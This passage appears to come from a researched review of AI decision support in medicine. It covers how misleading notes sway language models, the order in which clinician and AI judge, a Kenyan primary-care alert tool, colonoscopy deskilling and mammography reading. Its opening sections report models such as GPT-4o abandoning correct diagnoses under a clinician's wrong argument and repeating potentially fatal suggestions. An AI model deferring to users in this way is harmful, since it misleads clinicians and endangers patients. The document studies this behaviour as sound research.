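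The harm looks smaller than the benefit but should carry more weight. Much of the 20-point gain may come from the AI repeating a correct diagnosis the clinician had already thought of, which teaches the clinician little, though the AI might help by moving it up the list. Clinicians who have missed the diagnosis most need an independent opinion, and the AI became less useful to them.

Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. The notes also included bad next steps, some of which expert raters judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

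Resistance to bad arguments can also make a model hard to correct. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so at most 7% of the time, but it accepted a correct argument against its own wrong diagnosis only about 27% of the time. Neither model was therefore well suited to co-regulation, in which the clinician and the AI check each other. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that models tend to resist junior clinicians but follow senior ones more readily, even when the advice is wrong. Senior clinicians may therefore get the least independent second opinions.

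Lopez and colleagues found that misleading notes lowered the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence saying the clinician was unsure removed this loss and kept the benefit of expert notes, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

A simpler remedy is to withhold the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily change their answers to match the clinician's. The clinician can still judge first by writing down an answer, running the AI on the case without including that answer, and then comparing the two.

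### Dog X-rays and rare diseases

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing it.

Judging first made these radiologists more independent of the AI but not more accurate. When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent group reported it 71% of the time and the serial group 65%. Nearly all of this difference came from findings that did not need urgent care. The serial group revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and only about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. They were also less likely than the concurrent group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy was 91% for the concurrent group, 90% for the serial group and 94% for the AI alone.

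Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found almost the opposite pattern with rare hormonal diseases. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. On 82 cases, its top diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. Five junior specialists then used it serially, while three others and three residents used it concurrently. Accuracy was similar, ranging from 48% to 56% in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group.

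This time the doctors who had judged first ended up closer to the AI. In the serial group, the doctor was right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse, in 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% in the concurrent group. With PULSE's help, the serial doctors also corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses.

Differences between the two tasks may explain much of the contrast. A veterinary radiologist who has just assessed 33 findings has little reason to reconsider them for an AI that is only slightly more accurate. A junior specialist facing a disease they may never have seen has good reason to consider the answer of a system that is right far more often than they are. The serial doctors also had a separate step for reviewing PULSE's answer, which may have made them take it more seriously. But the two groups contained only 11 doctors with different levels of experience, so some of the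 difference may reflect the individual doctors rather than the order in which they and the AI judged.

### Decisions against the clock

In an emergency, a clinician may not have time to judge a case twice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with non-experts in the task. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In another, participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answers. Time pressure thus seems to make people stick with whichever judgment comes first. In a third experiment, participants under time pressure answered faster when they received advice at the start than when they received it later, with similar accuracy.

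Mastrianni and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers trained in trauma care. Participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds on an injured child and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a simulated AI displayed a running summary of the child's condition, either alone or followed by recommendations at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

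In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Other providers saw it but had already made up their minds. Providers had already entered 66 wrong answers when a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected only 15 of them. Earlier advice might have more influence, but in a real emergency an AI would have to base it on less information.

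Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80), while the summary alone made no significant difference. The recommendations probably do not explain the whole improvement, since accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations. The answers providers settled on before the report ended were also correct more often in the cases with recommendations (64%) than in those with the summary alone (55%), although the displays were the same up to that point. These figures exclude providers who later corrected a wrong answer, which explains some of the gap, but there were too few of them to explain all of it. Chance or easier cases may explain the rest.

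### One recommendation or several options

Designers could also try to protect a clinician's judgment by making the AI's advice less directive. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians made treatment decisions, not diagnoses, choosing how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure.

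The researchers chose complex cases, in which their AI was weak. Each physician saw one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
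|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No kind of advice significantly improved on working unaided, though the single recommendation came closest. The researchers found no sign that the less directive formats encouraged independent thinking, though they had expected them to.

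The single recommendation seems to have helped by giving physicians something to adjust. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a blood pressure drug added. These nearby plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one compared it to having someone watching over them. Some who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

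These physicians saw the AI's advice before giving any answer, yet they did much better than the AI, so people can keep their own judgment without committing to an answer first. Bad advice still influenced them, however. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

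### When committing first helps

The strongest support for having clinicians judge first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, which describes an experiment with physicians who thought aloud while making diagnoses. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, less well when it came with the case, and worst with no advice. Those who judged first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with nearly 800 participants in which even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

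But the benefit of judging first may depend on how hard the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's helped them with cases of medium difficulty but could make them worse at difficult ones. The proposed explanation is that senior experts resist an AI that contradicts a judgment they have already made.

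Clinicians who judge second do not always defer to the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. They did not always know whether the first opinion came from the AI or a colleague, so the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

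The best order also depends on how often the AI is right. The veterinary study gives a rough idea of the trade-off. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the AI's output from the start were 2 points more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If p is the share of findings that the AI gets right, then:

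gain from showing the AI first, in points = 2 × p − 4 × (1 − p)

On these numbers, showing the AI first is better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Showing it first would add about 1.6 points if the AI were right 94% of the time, and take away 1 point if it were right half the time. The study was small, so the break-even point is very uncertain, and it would change if missed diseases counted for more than false alarms.

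The evidence therefore does not support always having clinicians commit first. That order makes most sense when the clinician is at least as good as the AI at that type of case and has time to reconsider. When the AI is much better, or the decision cannot wait, early advice from the AI may be more useful. A hospital should not rely on the AI's average accuracy to decide which situation applies. The sepsis model's recommendations looked better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients, but this advantage disappeared in several groups of complex cases.

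Committing first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice, which hospitals need to find out whether that advice improves decisions or makes them worse. In Everett's study, physicians who saw the AI second took about 90 seconds longer per case than those who saw it first, once the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. A hospital that preferred to show the AI first could still ask for an unaided answer in a random tenth of cases, which would add about nine seconds per case on average.

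## An AI that interrupts clinicians in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks the notes that clinicians type during a primary care visit and interrupts them only if it finds a serious problem, so clinicians always make their own judgment first. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also supplied the advice in the first Lahore trial. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a one-year internship.

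### Green, yellow and red

In the system described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the record has five key fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the medications. Whenever the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

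Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. Even then, the clinician makes the final decision and can leave it as it is or change it, which triggers a new check.

In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

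Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

An earlier version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, its use rose from 4% to 47% of consultations in eight months, but overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice they need. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had asked for advice. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of them, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. It was potentially harmful in 115, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those.

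### Errors in 40,000 visits

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits on five-point scales, where a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool.

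From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). Clinicians with the tool made diagnostic errors in 29% of visits, compared with about 35% for those without it, and treatment errors in just under 50%, compared with about 57%.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether the diagnosis was wrong (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This disagreement adds noise to the ratings without favouring either group. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the diagnoses from the notes, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

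The main diagnosis was probably wrong in 23.2% of visits with the tool, compared with 26.5% without it. But clinicians missed additional diagnoses, like the two-year-old's anaemia, about as often with the tool (27.0%) as without it (26.7%). OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who did the rating and took part in the analysis.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits that triggered many checks. At these medians, a clinician using AI Consult would see about four patients in the time it takes to see five without it.

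### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

Early in the study, clinicians left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, where the software logged its alerts without showing them.

In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Selected clinicians at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders discussed cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

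The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% in the first month to 16% later, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% to 13%, though the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Coaching may not explain all of the increase, because Penda also repaired the software during the first month, when responses were slow and red alerts did not always appear. In that month, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had generated several red alerts, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

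Clinicians with the tool began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or just to write notes that pass the checks. Ranking them on unresolved alerts encourages both and penalizes clinicians who override a red alert for good reason.

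### A trial that followed patients

The 2025 study found fewer errors in the notes but no significant difference in how patients said they felt. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the effect on patients more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients by phone for 14 days.

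The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing which group each patient was in.

In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34).

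AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

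The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence. The adjusted benefit is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

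The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The physicians thought ignoring it was justified in only 18 of those 232 cases. Clinicians showed some ability to tell good alerts from bad. They ignored 40% of the 42 alerts that the physicians considered unsafe or inappropriate, compared with 22% of the appropriate ones, but they followed the other 25 at least in part.

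### Why better diagnoses might not show in outcomes

Most errors in primary care probably make no difference within two weeks. A child with a cold, for example, usually recovers even if misdiagnosed with tonsillitis. In the 2025 study, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they were not feeling better.

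Other errors do harm too slowly for a 14-day trial to detect. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke. But AI Consult showed no sign of helping with these errors either. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no more likely to diagnose malnutrition in young children with the tool than without it.

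The comparison group may have benefited from AI Consult too. Its clinicians worked alongside colleagues who had the tool, and many had probably used it themselves, because Penda had offered the button version at all 16 clinics in 2024. The trial also began only four days after the 2025 study ended.

Finally, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients. Hospitalisations and deaths are even rarer, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

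### Alert fatigue

Penda had to adjust AI Consult repeatedly to limit alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. In early testing, the model raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required more documentation than a busy clinic could manage. Penda rewrote the model's instructions to accept shorter histories but still raise a red alert for missing vital signs. It also fixed a fault where acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

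The share of alerts that are true depends on how often clinicians make mistakes, as well as on the software. Let r be the share of visits with a serious error, s the share of those visits that trigger an alert, and f the share of error-free visits that trigger one anyway. Then:

share of alerts that are true = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose that s is 60% and f is 10%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 visits at three error rates.

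| Visits with a serious error | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |

Software that is useful in the first clinic would be a nuisance in the third, so Penda's results may not carry over to a hospital where clinicians make fewer mistakes. The same problem arises within a single clinic if the tool works. As staff learn from the alerts and make fewer errors, a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false, so the threshold for interrupting clinicians has to rise.

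### When to interrupt

Interrupting only at red is meant to reserve clinicians' limited attention for pop-ups that are likely to matter, but it means many errors never trigger one. In the 2025 study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The widths of the study's confidence intervals give an estimate of the number of visits with each colour.

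| Last colour for the diagnosis | Visits per 100 (estimate) | Share with a diagnostic error | Errors per 100 visits (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 | 46% | 5 |
| Yellow | 47 | 35% | 17 |
| Green | 42 | 21% | 9 |

On these figures, pop-ups for red alone would interrupt 11 visits in 100 and cover about 5 of 31 errors. Adding pop-ups for yellow would cover 22 errors but interrupt 58 visits, and that is for only one of the five fields. Red alerts catch somewhat more than this suggests, because clinicians with the tool had already resolved some of those alerts by the last check. The yellow bell is a compromise that makes the advice available without forcing anyone to read it.

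No threshold for interruptions would help with errors that the model marks with a green tick. The model may miss some of these because it is shown the clinician's diagnosis before assessing it, and in experiments by Lopez and colleagues, clinicians' mistakes easily swayed GPT-4o. A green tick could also reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked again, much as unmarked mammograms seem to have reassured readers.

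Yellow alerts can also help clinicians find serious conditions. WEMU describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed the sign and the child "would have just gone home". A tool that showed only red alerts would not have prompted her to check.

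A fast heartbeat in a feverish baby usually has a harmless explanation, so a moderate level of concern was reasonable. But listening to the heart takes about a minute, and missing a heart defect can be very dangerous. A good rule for interrupting would therefore consider how much harm the possible error could do and how quickly the clinician can check for it, as well as how likely the clinician is to be wrong.

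## Endoscopists' performance when the AI is switched off

Njeri could follow up the yellow alert because she knew what a heart defect sounds like through a stethoscope. Clinicians can check an AI's output only while they can still do the task themselves. If working with AI erodes that ability (researchers call this deskilling), oversight gets weaker the longer a hospital uses the AI. Most of the medical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

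### A fall from 28% to 22%

The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial already under way at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first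 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Before they had AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

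The average number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that are most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). So the doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas, so the study cannot rule out a drop of nearly half.

### Other changes that winter

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so other changes that winter could explain the drop in performance. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired.

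Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than that count. However, patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than those seen in the autumn. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and the result hardly changed (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They could not adjust fully for the reason for referral, because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

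The colonoscopies with AI also suggest that something besides skill had changed. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, about 3 points lower than their own unaided rate in the autumn. If working with AI is at least as good as working without it, this drop must have another cause, such as patients with fewer adenomas, and that cause would account for at least half of the 6-point fall. However, the data cannot rule out that the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or that the 3-point drop was due to chance.

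The fall was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, though the difference between these falls could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at centres where they had started high. The researchers accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drift back towards the average. Regression explains why some groups fell more than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if rates across the four centres had been unusually high that autumn. Detection rates from earlier years would help to show whether they were.

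The researchers defend their finding by noting that detection fell at all four centres and among most of the endoscopists, which they told The Hospitalist "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to get worse over a few months for unrelated reasons. Critics objected that the study included only experienced doctors, and the researchers agree that beginners need separate study. In a published reply to letters about the study, they call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

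### Results from Norway, Japan and the United States

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of performance. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

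| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the trial was large enough to make a lasting 6-point fall unlikely. But the AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

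Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies and is well placed to compare them, but neither study tested this explanation. According to Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*, the Polish team could not check whether the doctors' performance recovered because the mix of patients changed again.

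A Japanese study makes the explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so unaided work continued alongside AI use, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates appeared to improve. Over three years, though, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could hide a modest harm from AI.

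Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that deskilling has made AI look better than it is. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points, but if the doctors in those trials did worse than usual without AI, part of that gain is illusory. A comparison with hospitals that have no AI avoids this problem. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports such a comparison from the US Veterans Health Administration, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of nearly 5 points. This is smaller than the gain in the trials, as we would expect if deskilling had inflated the trial results, but ordinary differences between trials and routine practice could also explain it.

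### Lost skill, missing skill and lapsed attention

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have lost the ability to recognise them. A trainee may never have acquired that ability, which educators call never-skilling. A doctor may also be fully able to recognise adenomas but search less carefully after getting used to AI assistance.

Lapsed attention fits the Polish result better than lost skill. On average, each endoscopist had used the AI in only about 40 to 60 colonoscopies, after performing more than 2,000 over their career. A skill built over decades seems unlikely to fade that fast, but a habit of waiting for the software's marks could form within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. However, the Polish doctors could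 see from the screen when the AI was marking targets, so lapsed attention can explain their results only if the habit carried over to colonoscopies without AI.

True loss of skill probably takes longer. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. The same article covers an experiment that looks more like never-skilling. Of 52 software engineers who completed a coding task, those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those without.

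Researchers cannot identify the cause of a reduced detection rate from the rate alone, so they would need other tests. They could show endoscopists recordings that contain known polyps and ask them to concentrate, or they could take the AI away and follow the endoscopists' detection rate week by week.

| Cause | Score on recordings, with full concentration | After the AI is taken away |
|---|---|---|
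| Lost skill | Lower than before AI | Recovers gradually with practice |
| Never acquired | Lower than that of trainees taught without AI | Stays low until someone teaches the skill |
| Lapsed attention | As good as before AI | Recovers quickly once the doctor searches carefully |

Eye tracking would also help show whether a doctor missed a polyp because they looked straight at it without recognising it or because they never looked at that part of the bowel. The Polish study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

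For trainees, the best test would be to randomise beginners to learn with or without AI, then examine both groups unaided. The existing evidence is weaker but mildly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better when working independently, but the study had only six endoscopists, so individual talent could explain the difference. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after using AI, but all had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and beginners might respond differently.

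### Whether the old skill still matters

Some doctors doubt that every lost skill is worth saving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) likewise describe "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists put less effort into spotting polyps and more into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

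Chehade's comparison works when the new technology can deal with its own failures, which polyp software cannot yet do. In the Veterans study, the software did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that Pedersen and colleagues say may cause a substantial share of the cancers that appear between colonoscopies. Endoscopists still have to find these lesions largely by themselves, even if the AI is never switched off.

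### Lessons from aviation

Airlines faced the same problem decades ago, when pilots who relied on automation became slower to notice faults and less ready to take over. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 trusted the automatic throttle to hold their speed, not realising they had set it up wrongly. The plane became too slow and crashed at San Francisco. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, draws on this history to propose safeguards for medicine.

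One proposal is that doctors treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot, staying in command and working actively alongside the software. The name alone would change little, since a doctor can watch a copilot as passively as an autopilot. It would be more useful to give doctors regular tasks that keep them involved. Pilots, for example, check their altitude, fuel and remaining flight time against the flight plan at set intervals.

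Pilots also practise manual flying on routine flights, when the weather is good or the workload is low. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians similarly handle a minimum number of cases without AI. These cases would also allow each clinician's unaided performance to be measured against a standard. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already does this for the people who grade its images, but most doctors face no such test after their specialty exams.

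The third practice borrowed from aviation is scenario training. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Ong and colleagues propose simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians practise deciding when to trust, question or override it. They also propose unannounced breaks from AI in routine work, and suggest withholding AI from trainees until they have basic competence. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, prefers to let trainees use AI after they have interpreted each image themselves. The European endoscopy society's position, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), also requires basic competence in standard endoscopy, along with continuous monitoring of performance.

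### Untested remedies

No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures prevents deskilling in medicine. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The traffic-light display in the second Lahore trial reduced the immediate effect of wrong advice, which is a separate problem from deskilling.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided practice is enough. After the AI was introduced, endoscopists still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, far more than any hospital is likely to require. If the fall in detection was real, this practice did not prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, since doctors working without AI do not learn which polyps they missed. The software could run silently during these sessions and show its findings before the doctor finishes, so that the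 doctor can look again.

Unaided practice may also lead to missed adenomas. If AI adds 5 percentage points to the detection rate, as the Veterans study suggests, doing a tenth of colonoscopies without it would leave adenomas undetected in about five more of every 1,000 patients. Having the clinician judge first, as Wu proposes for images, avoids this because every patient still gets the AI's help.

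Benchmarking individual endoscopists is difficult because their detection rates vary by chance. An endoscopist whose true detection rate is 28% could score from about 19% to 37% over 100 colonoscopies. Reliably detecting a fall to 22% in one doctor would take roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and another 800 afterwards, whereas the Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 in each period. A hospital could pool results across its doctors, but that would hide individual problems. Testing doctors on recordings with known polyps would take far fewer cases, because every doctor would see the same ones. These tests would still miss lapses of attention, since doctors who know they are being tested will search more carefully than usual.

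## Mammograms sorted by AI for one reader or two

In breast screening, AI can determine how many doctors read a mammogram. The best evidence on this comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which software scored each mammogram and used the score to assign it to one radiologist or two.

### Double reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Difficult images go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on the MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each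 extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Double reading still misses cancers. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, cites studies in which 14% to 35% of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds had been visible on the previous mammogram and were counted as missed. One reason is that cancer is rare among the women screened. Gommers quotes the researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans, who observed that people often miss what they rarely find.

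### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

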